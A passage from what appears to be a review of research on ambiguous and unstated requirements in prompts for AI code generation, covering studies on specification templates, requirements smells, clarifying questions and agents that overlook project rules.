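Jia and colleagues built SpecFix, a tool that uses disagreement among a model's programs to edit the prompt. It collects twenty programs from the model, groups them by behaviour, and checks which groups reproduce the worked examples in the task description. If any group reproduces them all, SpecFix treats the largest such group as the intended reading. If none does, the model corrects the most common program until it fits the examples. The model then compares the chosen program with the rejected ones and makes a small edit to the text that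 should allow only the chosen behaviour. SpecFix repeats this up to three times.

In one task, the program had to delete "repeating" connections in a network. All twenty programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy of each connection and deleted the rest, but the task's example removed every copy of a repeated connection. Grouping alone would have missed the error because all twenty programs did the same thing. SpecFix detected the conflict with the example and added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input." DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the correct program.

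Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, SpecFix edited about 24% of the tasks and raised the pass rate on those by about a third. For the 33 HumanEval+ tasks it edited with DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 46% to 67%. The average gain over all tasks was 4.3 percentage points. The edits usually improved other models' results too, which suggests that the problem was in the original text and not just in one model's behavior.

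Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. When Jia and colleagues had SpecFix only reduce disagreement, GPT-4o's pass rate on HumanEval+ rose by 0.9%. When SpecFix only matched the examples, the rate rose by 4.2%, and when it did both, the rate rose by 6.8%. An example adds information from the writer, whereas agreement only shows what the model tends to do. Without examples, SpecFix favours the most common reading. The office manager gave no example, so if most of the programs used the date last changed, SpecFix would write that mistake into the instruction.

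### Requirements smells in prompts

Requirements smells are wording patterns that signal poor quality, such as a vague pronoun or a weak verb like "may". They are easier to detect than real ambiguity, so checking for them would be useful if they predicted failures.

Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, tested how flawed wording affects tracing, the job of matching requirements to the code that implements them. They wrote 94 requirements for five small games, then wrote versions of 72 of them that contained "smells", which are signs of possible defects such as ambiguity. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had to decide whether the code implemented each requirement and, if so, in which lines. With clean requirements, the models were right about whether a requirement was implemented about 95% of the time. That accuracy fell by about one percentage point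 for every additional 10% of the requirements that contained smells. The effect on finding the right lines was not statistically significant, though it came close (p = 0.055).

The kind of smell made more difference. On the first question, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time with syntactic smells, such as the passive voice, and 83% of the time with semantic smells. But the semantic group included requirements that contradicted each other or gave conflicting numbers, which are more serious faults than clumsy wording.

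Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, reused four of the games and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write the code. The code tended to pass fewer tests when the requirements had more smells. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 72.5% to 57.5% on a card game, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 88.0% to 77.6% on a dice game. Both models stayed above 88% on a brick-breaking game. None of the correlations was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but each rested on only five data points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

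Some smells are harmless because the reader can work out what the writer meant. In one smelly version, a dice count of 2 "shall be tripled" and an even count "shall be halved". Two is even, so the rules conflict if taken literally, but most readers would treat 2 as an exception. Counting smells in a prompt therefore has the same weakness as counting ambiguous sentences in a requirements document, which is that the count includes harmless cases.

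### How this compares with human readers

People and models both settle on a default reading of ambiguous wording. People also become less consistent when the text is poor. In Vogelsang and colleagues' study, two researchers separately judged which requirements the code implemented. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.9 for clean requirements and 0.74 for those with "smells", or signs of poor quality.

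The two settled their remaining differences in meetings. For the models, the researchers ran each prompt five times and took a majority vote. A majority vote always selects the most common reading, whereas one person with a good reason can change everyone's mind in a meeting. The customer workshops in De Bruijn and Dekkers's cancelled project served the same purpose as these meetings, on a larger scale.

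Human teams that don't talk to each other lose this advantage. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes using language models to search for gaps in network protocol specifications, then testing two programs that separate teams had built from those specifications. The programs behaved differently in 60 cases, and in 32 of these they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. The human advantage seems to come more from being able to discuss the text with someone who knows the answer than from reading carefully.

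### Do stronger models narrow the gap?

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted details from 419 programming problems and let models either ask about them or write code straight away. GPT-4o solved 35.0% of the complete problems and 27.2% of the incomplete ones, while GPT-5 solved 52.5% and 41.1%. GPT-5 did better on both, but each model solved about 22% fewer problems when details were missing. Extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on complete problems from 48.8% to 50.0% but lowered it on incomplete ones from 38.2% to 34.3%.

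Newer models seem better at finding out what is missing. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), nine models had to build software from a client's incomplete requirements. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% for clarifying the requirements and completed 67 of the 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3 Flash, which completed the fewest tasks (39), scored 73.2%. Models that clarified better also tended to complete more tasks (r = 0.89), though general ability could explain much of that. It is also unclear how many of GPT-6 Astra's 33 failures came from misunderstanding the client, because building whole programs is hard even with complete requirements.

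The kind of ambiguity may also matter less to newer models. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 81% and 88% on each of six kinds when it could draw on the user's earlier sessions. However, each test session combined two kinds, which would make any differences between them harder to detect.

Agents in everyday use still guess when instructions are ambiguous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on unclear instructions for maintaining computer systems. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and cues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected their behaviour.

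In September 2026, Villamizar and colleagues still considered it an open question whether newer models are as sensitive to poor wording as older ones. Answering it would require testing models such as GPT-6 Astra on paired clear and ambiguous versions, using a method like that of Yang and colleagues.

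## What do people leave unsaid, and can a model supply it?

Readers can question an ambiguous sentence, but a need that nobody wrote down gives them nothing to question. In the cancelled project that De Bruijn and Dekkers studied, such omissions caused far more trouble than ambiguous wording. Whether a model can fill these gaps depends on why the person left the need out and whether anyone has written it down elsewhere.

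### Why needs go unstated

People leave things out all the time, and it usually works. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues note in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that this saves everyone the tedium of spelling out each detail, provided they share an understanding of what they omit. An office manager who asks an administrator to delete unused files doesn't add that the server must still start up afterwards, because any administrator would take that for granted. Omissions cause problems when the person receiving the request lacks that shared understanding.

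*Unknown knowns* (2011) gives four reasons why customers may not pass on something they know. They may withhold it to gain some advantage, not realise that it is worth mentioning, try to explain it but lack the words, or not even know that they know it. The last three produce tacit requirements.

Researchers often sort knowledge by what the customer and the analyst are each aware of. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi recorded interviews for *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2016), which is the source of the definitions below and all the examples except the office manager's.

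| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer says it and the analyst understands it | The office manager says that unused files should go |
| Known unknown | The customer has not said it, but the analyst suspects that the customer knows it | An official wants a website for monitoring EU-funded projects. The analyst realises that some monitoring process must already exist, and asks about it |
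| Unknown known | The customer knows it but does not say it, and the analyst has no idea that it exists | An art historian knows that many photo libraries hold only paper prints, but does not think this matters for the software |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them knows it | A customer and an analyst plan a smart lift, and neither thinks of safety certification |

A prompt contains only what its writer thinks to say. Human analysts have other ways to learn the rest, which Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) compare in *Requirements Elicitation*. They think open-ended questions can uncover unknown knowns, and that watching people work can do so by luck, but they see limited potential in workshops and prototypes. They offer no reliable method for finding unknown unknowns. Observation also takes a long time. For *Knowns and unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) held 9 interviews and spent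 over 80 hours watching people in the maritime industry, and concluded that the observation had uncovered essential information.

Practitioners cite omissions more often than any other requirements problem. In the NaPiRE survey (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering), published by Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues in 2017, respondents from 228 companies in ten countries picked their five most serious problems from a list. Of these respondents, 48% chose incomplete or hidden requirements, 41% chose poor communication with the customer, and 33% chose requirements so abstract that they allow several interpretations. This order is consistent with the defects in the cancelled project. However, the survey collected opinions rather than counting defects, and "incomplete or hidden" covers both needs the customer never voiced and needs an engineer forgot to record.

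### When a misunderstanding helps

Ferrari and colleagues found that ambiguity can be useful in conversation, because clearing it up often brings out something the customer had not mentioned. They held 34 interviews with 18 people, who played customers with their own ideas for new software. Eleven were experts in fields such as health care and art history, and seven were software engineers. The same researcher played the analyst every time and noted each moment when he could not follow the customer or found that he had misunderstood, which produced 232 fragments of speech.

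The art historian, for example, mentioned the "connoisseurship method". The analyst had never heard the term, so he asked what it meant and learned that experts attribute a painting by comparing it with the artist's earlier work. In another interview, a physician said the aim of a diagnostic program was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists, but later complained about family doctors who prescribed antihistamines when the patient needed antibiotics. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main aim was to help family doctors recognise a condition that might be severe.

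The researchers then judged what each fragment had revealed. With the field experts, 61% of the fragments led to unstated facts about the field, 15% led to unstated requirements, and only 4% revealed nothing new. With the software engineers, 59% led to unstated requirements, 12% led to facts about the field, and only 9% revealed nothing new.

These shares are probably too favorable. Ferrari and colleagues say the interviews were not a rigorous study, and the people who developed the theory also conducted the interviews and classified the results. The analyst could list only the misunderstandings he noticed, at the time or later. If he misunderstood something and never found out, he asked no question about it and the knowledge stayed hidden.

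That limit matters for AI because a model that silently picks one reading of "used" misses the chance to ask about it. If it had asked, the office manager might have mentioned the price list.

### The argument from training data

Breaux and Singhal expect models to do badly with tacit knowledge. Models learn from recorded text, audio and video, and a need that nobody voices is unlikely to appear there. When a model answers from memory, its accuracy depends on how many relevant documents it has learned from, so it should be poor on unvoiced needs. They add that models make up more on topics with little documentation, and that people tend to trust fluent text whether or not it is correct. People may therefore fail to challenge a wrong guess.

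The argument is convincing for knowledge that nobody has put into words. But a need that one customer leaves unsaid may be one that other people have described many times. Breaux and Singhal mention people who don't realise what they know and people who struggle to express it. They give less weight to people who keep quiet because the point seems obvious, and what seems obvious is often common knowledge that appears in a model's training data. They do accept that nobody needs to tell a model to reply in the language of the question. An agent can also open files, so it doesn't have to rely only on its training.

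For the office manager's instruction, the unstated needs could be in three different places:

- **Public convention.** Administrators' guides advise people to check that a backup exists before deleting anything for good.
- **Local records.** A settings file on the server shows whether it updates last-opened dates.
- **Someone's head.** The manager remembers last year's argument about the insurance papers, and nobody took notes.

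Breaux and Singhal's argument applies fully only to the manager's memory, because a model should already have learned the convention and an agent can find the setting by searching for it.

### Conventions that models already know

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of them, and the researchers checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 against all 20. They counted a model as supplying an unstated requirement only if at least 98% of its outputs met it.

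By this strict measure, the models guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, where they guessed 70.7%. They did worst on conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, guessing 22.9%. One example is warning a traveller about the weather. The models also guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from existing prompts, so developers seem to state a good deal that they could leave out.

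The list of requirements may have favoured the models. GPT-4o extracted some of them from published prompts and proposed the rest, and human annotators then chose the ones they found important. A requirement that a model would never propose had little chance of being included.

Relying on a model's guesses is also risky because they can change without warning. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text unless the prompt asked for it. Across the updates that Yang, Shi and colleagues examined, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

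### Facts that an agent could look up

Software projects write down many of their local rules, so they offer a good test of whether agents consult what is available. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote a small program to check each one. General knowledge helps little with such rules, because only 1.5% resembled a rule in another project and some conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one.

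GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 worked on 500 tasks. The researchers told the agents where the rules were and instructed them to look before starting, but the agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. They fixed the reported problem in roughly 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it, but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

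When the researchers put all of a project's rules into one local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by about nine percentage points on average. The agents still broke roughly a third of the applicable rules, so failure to search explains only part of the problem. Some of the recorded violations may be errors in the checking programs, since human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of the ones they sampled. Many of the rules are also minor, such as a limit of 71 characters on a summary line.

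Other kinds of written guidance have had modest effects. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which an architecture document made a model's code fit the intended design better. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites another in which instruction files written by developers slightly raised agents' success, while files written by a model slightly lowered it.

Outside software projects, agents also neglect to look for what the user left unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 simulated phone tasks, each with an unstated need that the agent could discover by checking the phone. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone's settings show stereo sound with the balance pushed to one side. An agent that only connects the earphones has followed the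 instruction, but the two listeners won't hear the same thing. The agent also has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound setting changes.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models and met every need in 48.3% of the tasks. This score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one succeeded. In 156 partly successful attempts where the agent could have found the missing fact, it often acted on the phone's initial state without checking anything else, such as the calendar or the accessibility settings.

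### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR, which evaluates AI models, has twice compared automatic tests with human judgement. Both studies used pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or send back.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. 38% of the agent's attempts passed tests that the projects' developers had written and the agent could not see. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours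 per task.

METR read all the task descriptions and judged that none required private knowledge, because these projects discuss their work in public and document it well. If that is right, most of what the agent missed was general good practice and the projects' written standards, which it could have known or looked up.

For the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who or what had written the code. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even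 after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. But the comparison also favored the models in one way, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

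Maintainers accepted 68% of the changes that their own projects had once merged. They were probably applying some standards that no document contains, although old code and the lack of the usual automatic checks may also have made them stricter. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI notes that tasks of this kind often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. An agent that receives only the description misses whatever people settled in the discussion.

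Code that passes its tests can also cause failures later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project whose developers had defined an alternative name for use throughout one module. An agent doing the same task fixed only the faults that the tests covered and did not define the name. Its code passed those tests and the tests for the next task. Later code relied on the missing name, so 8 of 10 tests failed in a further task for a reason unrelated to that task.

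### Do better models infer more?

Some evidence suggests that models get better at inferring needs as they improve, which would shrink the gaps without any change in how people write prompts. In the study by Yang, Shi and colleagues, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which includes following a project's standards.

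Progress has been uneven, though. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks, GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Extended reasoning added at most 1.5 points. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest coding tasks but followed more of the projects' rules than GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.7 Flash. Programming skill and attention to unstated needs seem to be partly separate abilities.

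None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra, which did well at clarifying a client's incomplete requirements in *SWE-Clar*. That result suggests newer models are better at noticing that something is missing, but it doesn't show how often they would open the right settings file unprompted.

### What only a person knows

*From Requirements to Code* (Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes what developers add when a model lacks local knowledge. It draws on interviews with 18 practitioners at 14 companies between November 2024 and February 2025. The practitioners' documented requirements were too abstract to use as prompts. One developer more or less copied an item from the requirements catalogue to ask ChatGPT for a command interface to a measuring instrument, and never got anything ready to use. Developers first broke each requirement into programming tasks, then added details such as the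 libraries to use, the data formats, the existing code and the company's rules for running software.

A coding agent in 2026 can read much of this from the project's files. It will have more trouble with a phrase like "cloud-native". At one company, the term stood for a set of expectations about how an application should look and what it should run on. The product owner there said that "no model knows what specifications we have for how things are to be built". A model has learned the term's public meaning, so it may not ask what the company means by it.

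Some of what the developers contributed was also tacit. A software architect in the study said that breaking a requirement into steps was hard to describe because it happened subconsciously. Another developer said that someone who has to think of every detail and write it into the prompt no longer needs the AI.

Developers have traditionally discovered many missing requirements while writing the code. Breaux and Singhal give the example of a programmer who connects an audio library and finds that it accepts only certain recording formats, which nobody had mentioned. The programmer would decide on the spot how to handle this, often without documenting it. When an agent writes the code, it makes that decision, and people may not learn about the decision until they test the result.

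A model can ask users about needs they haven't stated, but it may not ask about the right things. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) compares several AI interviewers by how many unstated needs they draw out. Two that relied on free conversation found under 1% of the needs about visual style, while one with a structured guide to what it should cover found 55%.

Sometimes an unstated requirement surfaces only when an expert sees the wrong result. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the project's style and pass every test, yet break an unwritten business rule, which an expert notices at once. The paper recommends storing the rejected patch in the project as a counterexample, together with the rule it broke, so that automatic checks can reject the same mistake next time. If the team only discusses the rule, the next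 agent won't know it. Adding the rule to a document would help less than a check, since the agents in Dang and colleagues' experiment broke about a third of the rules they had in a file.

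## Which parts of a written specification prevent failures?

Nobody can write down every rule a program must follow, so people who give work to a model have to choose which ones to state. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) compared three ways of preparing a request to ChatGPT. A short template made little difference at first, but a longer one that asked for particular kinds of rules cut failures by almost half.

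Four kinds of rule matter most in what follows. The examples are for the office manager's program that deletes old files.

- An invariant is a property that must hold in every valid run of a program. After any run, every file that someone opened in the past year is still there.
- A negative requirement is a statement of what the system must not do. The program must never delete a file that has no backup.
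- A tie-breaking rule settles which of several acceptable results to choose. If deleting some of the old files would free enough space, the program deletes the oldest first.
- An acceptance criterion is a condition, stated in advance, by which someone will accept or reject the result. Given a price list that someone opened yesterday, when the program runs, then the price list remains.

### Three levels of specification

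The participants were 72 people who had taken a requirements engineering course within the previous five years. Each of them did one of two small Python tasks with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest times for a meeting, and the other was to check whether the available resources could cover a set of requests. Everyone with the same task read the same description, but the three groups of 24 prepared differently:

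- The first group wrote no specification and could start prompting at once.
- The second group filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The third group filled in a detailed template with the goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements (what the program should do), constraints, invariants, negative requirements, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

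All participants also wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers then ran each program against 33 tests that neither the participant nor the model had seen.

### What the meeting task leaves open

The meeting task is to write a function that takes a day's existing events and a desired duration and returns a list of possible start times. A slot "should respect typical working hours" and "should not conflict with existing events". Turning either phrase into code requires further decisions, even though both sound clear. The rules below are one possible set, and the hidden tests may have required others.

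| What is open | A rule that would settle it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours: when does the day begin and end, and must the meeting finish by then? | Every suggested meeting starts at 09:00 or later and ends by 17:00. | Invariant |
| Overlaps: what if existing events overlap each other or arrive out of order? | No suggested meeting shares any time with any existing event, whatever order the events come in. | Invariant |
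| Boundaries: can a meeting start at the minute another one ends? | The function must not reject a start time just because two meetings would be back to back. | Negative requirement |
| Ordering: which of the many possible start times go in the list, and in what order? | The list contains only starts on the hour or half hour, earliest first. | Tie-breaking rule |

Let s be a suggested start, d the meeting's duration, and a and b the start and end of an existing event. The overlap rule requires s + d ≤ a or s ≥ b for every suggestion and every event, which means the new meeting must end no later than the event starts or start no earlier than the event ends. The formula permits back-to-back meetings because ≤ and ≥ allow the two times to be equal, while < and > would forbid them.

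Suppose the day has events at 10:00–12:00, 10:30–11:00 and 13:00–14:00, and someone wants to book a one-hour meeting. The rules in the table allow seven start times: 09:00, 12:00, 14:00, 14:30, 15:00, 15:30 and 16:00. If the rules also forbid back-to-back meetings, only four remain. If instead a meeting only has to start before 17:00, there are eight, because 16:30 also counts.

The overlapping events can also cause an ordinary bug. A simple program might go through the events in order of start time and, after each one, move to its end time. After the 10:30–11:00 event it would be at 11:00, so it would offer 11:00 and 11:30 even though the first event lasts until noon. Participants would never see this mistake if their tests contained no overlapping events, but writing down the overlap invariant would give them a reason to test for it.

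### What the detailed template changed

The table shows the average number of hidden tests each group failed, then the share of each kind of test it failed.

| | No specification | Light template | Detailed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Invariant violations | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Omitted constraints | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
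| Edge-case failures | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Tie-breaking failures | 8.33% | 0% | 0% |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the detailed one by 47.2%. Even with the detailed template, the programs failed about a third of the tests, and only one of the 72 passed them all. Neither the number and length of people's prompts nor their experience with Python or language models explained the difference. But filling in the detailed template also made people plan, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the text.

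A simple comparison of the three groups found a clear difference (p < 0.001). A second model, which accounted for the task, estimated that the detailed group had 0.48 times as many failures as the group with no specification (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). This result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.029 to 0.205. The interval is surprisingly wide given the simple comparison, whose figures imply a standard deviation of about five tests within each group. That makes a gap of ten tests between groups of 24 nearly seven times its standard error. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the study used only two small tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

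A more serious limit is that the researchers based the tests on the task description and on hidden rules they chose because they considered them plausible. A participant who specified a working day from 08:00 to 18:00 could fail a test that assumed 09:00 to 17:00, even if the program did what the participant asked for. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be disagreements about what the program should do. In ordinary work, the person giving the instruction usually knows the office hours and only has to remember to mention them.

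Participants also left some specified rules out of their prompts, so the model never received them. Those with the detailed template mentioned 60% of their specified elements, compared with 45% for those with the light template. Participants who mentioned more of these elements had fewer failures on average (14.06 against 19.46), but this difference was not significant after adjustment.

### Which kinds of rule made the difference?

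Onagh and Nayebi also related each element of a specification to success on the hidden tests. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of passing a test when the specification contains the element with the odds when it doesn't. If a program would otherwise pass 40% of the tests, a ratio of 2.62 corresponds to passing about 64%. The ratio was 2.80 for functional requirements, 2.62 for both invariants and negative requirements, 1.99 for tie-breaking rules and 1.48 for exception handling. The ratio of 1.36 for constraints was not statistically significant. The ratio for acceptance criteria was 0.37, so people who wrote them did worse.

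These figures are correlations, and they are weak evidence about any single element because the two templates had different headings. Only the detailed template asked for functional requirements, invariants, negative requirements and tie-breaking rules, and only the light one asked for acceptance criteria. The two groups' average scores give an odds ratio of 2.80 between the detailed and the light template. This is exactly the figure for functional requirements, so that figure in effect compares the two groups again. The result for acceptance criteria looks like the same comparison in reverse, since 1 divided by 0.37 is 2.7.

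Onagh and Nayebi suggest that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications, and do not conclude that the criteria did harm. The templates are a simpler explanation. To find out which element matters, researchers would have to add one heading at a time.

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, varied the amount of detail in prompts for several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The most useful details seemed to be exact inputs and outputs, the treatment of edge cases, and a breakdown of the work into steps. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 66.7% of a set of parallel-programming tasks with the original prompts and 96.7% with the most detailed ones. But GPT-4.1 had access to the correct solutions when it drafted the detailed prompts, and the researchers revised them until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B usually succeeded. A breakdown into steps is also part of the solution rather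 than a requirement, so some of the gain came from telling the model how to do the work.

### Content matters more than headings

A template can help by making a person think of more rules or by presenting the rules in a form that a model handles better. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested the second possibility with newer models. A model wrote a short function from a brief request that left out some rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the function, and any failed tests guided a repair. Hidden tests checked whether the final code was correct.

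In the first eight tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 functions, of which 30 were wrong. What the tester could see made a large difference to how many of those 30 it caught:

| What the tester received | Faulty functions caught |
|---|---|
| The request only | 0 of 30 |
| The request and an instruction to plan a test for each behaviour | 2 of 30 |
| The request and an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 of 30 |
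| The request and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

A plain paragraph did almost as well as a list, and planning without the rules achieved almost nothing. In the template experiment, the benefit probably came from the rules that the headings reminded people of, rather than from the layout of the text ChatGPT received.

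Stronger models still needed the rules. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the functions, 54% of its first drafts were correct. After testing and repair, that rose to 62% if the tester had only the advice about edge cases and to 100% if it had the rules. With GPT-5.3-codex in every role, on a set of 12 tasks, the figures after repair were 72% with the advice and 100% with the rules. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part and the request was complete, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts.

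This design favors the rules, because the tester receives much of what the hidden tests will check. The researchers partly addressed this by adding six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the check digit in a book's ISBN. On those tasks, tests based on the rules caught every fault, while tests based on general advice caught 32%. This shows that the researchers did not pick convenient edge cases, but the tester still had to guess answers in one condition that it was given in the other. The study supports only the modest conclusion that a strong model does not reliably guess such rules and that advice to be careful is a poor substitute for them.

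A tester that guesses can also reject correct code. When told to test edge cases without being given the rules, the tester assumed three times that a function for naming spreadsheet columns should report an error for column 0, but the reference program returned an empty string. On three tasks of this kind, such guesses led the tester to reject correct code in 33% of checks, while the tester with the rules rejected none.

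### Rules that are safe to leave out

A specification can leave out some rules because models follow them anyway. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) found that whether models followed an unstated rule depended almost entirely on which rule it was. They removed rules from the descriptions of 49 short programming problems and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 the shortened descriptions, along with one test. Among the solutions that passed that test, an average of 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 broke at least one removed rule.

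For nearly every problem, either all of a model's passing solutions broke a rule or none did. Both models always listed prime factors in ascending order without being told to, because the usual method produces them that way. Another problem asked for a program that swaps capital and small letters, and the removed rule was to reverse the text if it contained no letters. All five of a model's solutions missed this rule, as any human reader would have. The averages therefore depend on how unusual the removed rules were and could be very different for another set of problems.

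Other parts of a prompt can also make up for a missing rule. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on task descriptions altered by removing a constraint, making words vaguer or adding typos. The changes clearly reduced correctness on HumanEval, whose descriptions are short. They had almost no net effect on competition problems, which also state limits and formats and give worked examples, because about as many solutions became correct as became wrong.

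In one of those competition problems, a model used a wrong shortcut to find the shortest route through a set of cities. When Akli and colleagues deleted the upper limit on road lengths, the model wrote the correct program. They think the limit had triggered the wrong method. Random variation between attempts would also produce equal numbers of gains and losses, but they found 69 problems on which results improved consistently across several models. Writing more is therefore not always better, though few people could predict which true statement will cause a model to make a mistake.

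### When a requirement changes

After the first submission, Onagh and Nayebi gave everyone a new requirement, which for the meeting task was that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. This is hard to add because the original function receives only a list of events and a duration, so it may have no way to determine the day.

The researchers counted regressions, meaning tests that a program passed before the change and failed afterwards. Two programs regressed in the group with no specification, two in the light-template group and four in the detailed-specification group. From these counts and the number of tests lost, they conclude that detailed specifications lead to more frequent but shallower regressions.

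Only eight programs regressed, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. The published averages work out at about two lost tests in the first group, nine in the second and four in the third. Each affected program in the detailed group lost about one test, about the same as in the group without a specification. Losses per affected program were higher in the light-template group, where two people accounted for all nine lost tests.

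On a five-point scale of hidden-test performance, the light-template group's overall score rose from 2.55 to 3.96 after people had revised their specifications and code, close to the detailed group's 4.13. The group without specifications only rose from 2.13 to 2.33, although its members also had a second attempt. The scale is coarse and some of the expected answers had changed, but a light template may help much more once people revise the specifications they wrote with it.

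### How well people judged their own programs

Before seeing any results, participants predicted how well their programs would do on the hidden tests. Those with no specification overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points, both before and after the requirement changed. Before the change, those with the light template overestimated by about 6 points, and those with the detailed template underestimated by about 22.

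The group with the detailed specification wrote better programs than the group with no specification but trusted them less. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and results, but the detailed group underestimated its programs about as much as the other group overestimated its own. Underestimating is usually the less harmful mistake, since it leads to unnecessary checking rather than to the release of faulty code.

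The caution may come from writing the rules oneself. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers judged rules that a model had written as executable checks. They judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If a model fills in the template, people may not become as wary as the participants who filled it in themselves.

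### Teaching people to state requirements

Templates help people include rules as they write. Another approach is to train people beforehand. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 30 people with little or no background in language technology. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce small applications, such as a noughts-and-crosses game or a travel adviser, after trying the game or reading sample conversations. They did two tasks before training and two different ones afterwards.

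The 40 minutes of training took two forms:

- Fifteen people practised stating requirements. They described a Tetris game and an email proofreader to a tutoring chatbot, which compared their descriptions with a reference list and hinted at what was missing or wrong. If someone wrote only that keys should move the pieces, the system could show them a game in which pieces also moved upwards.
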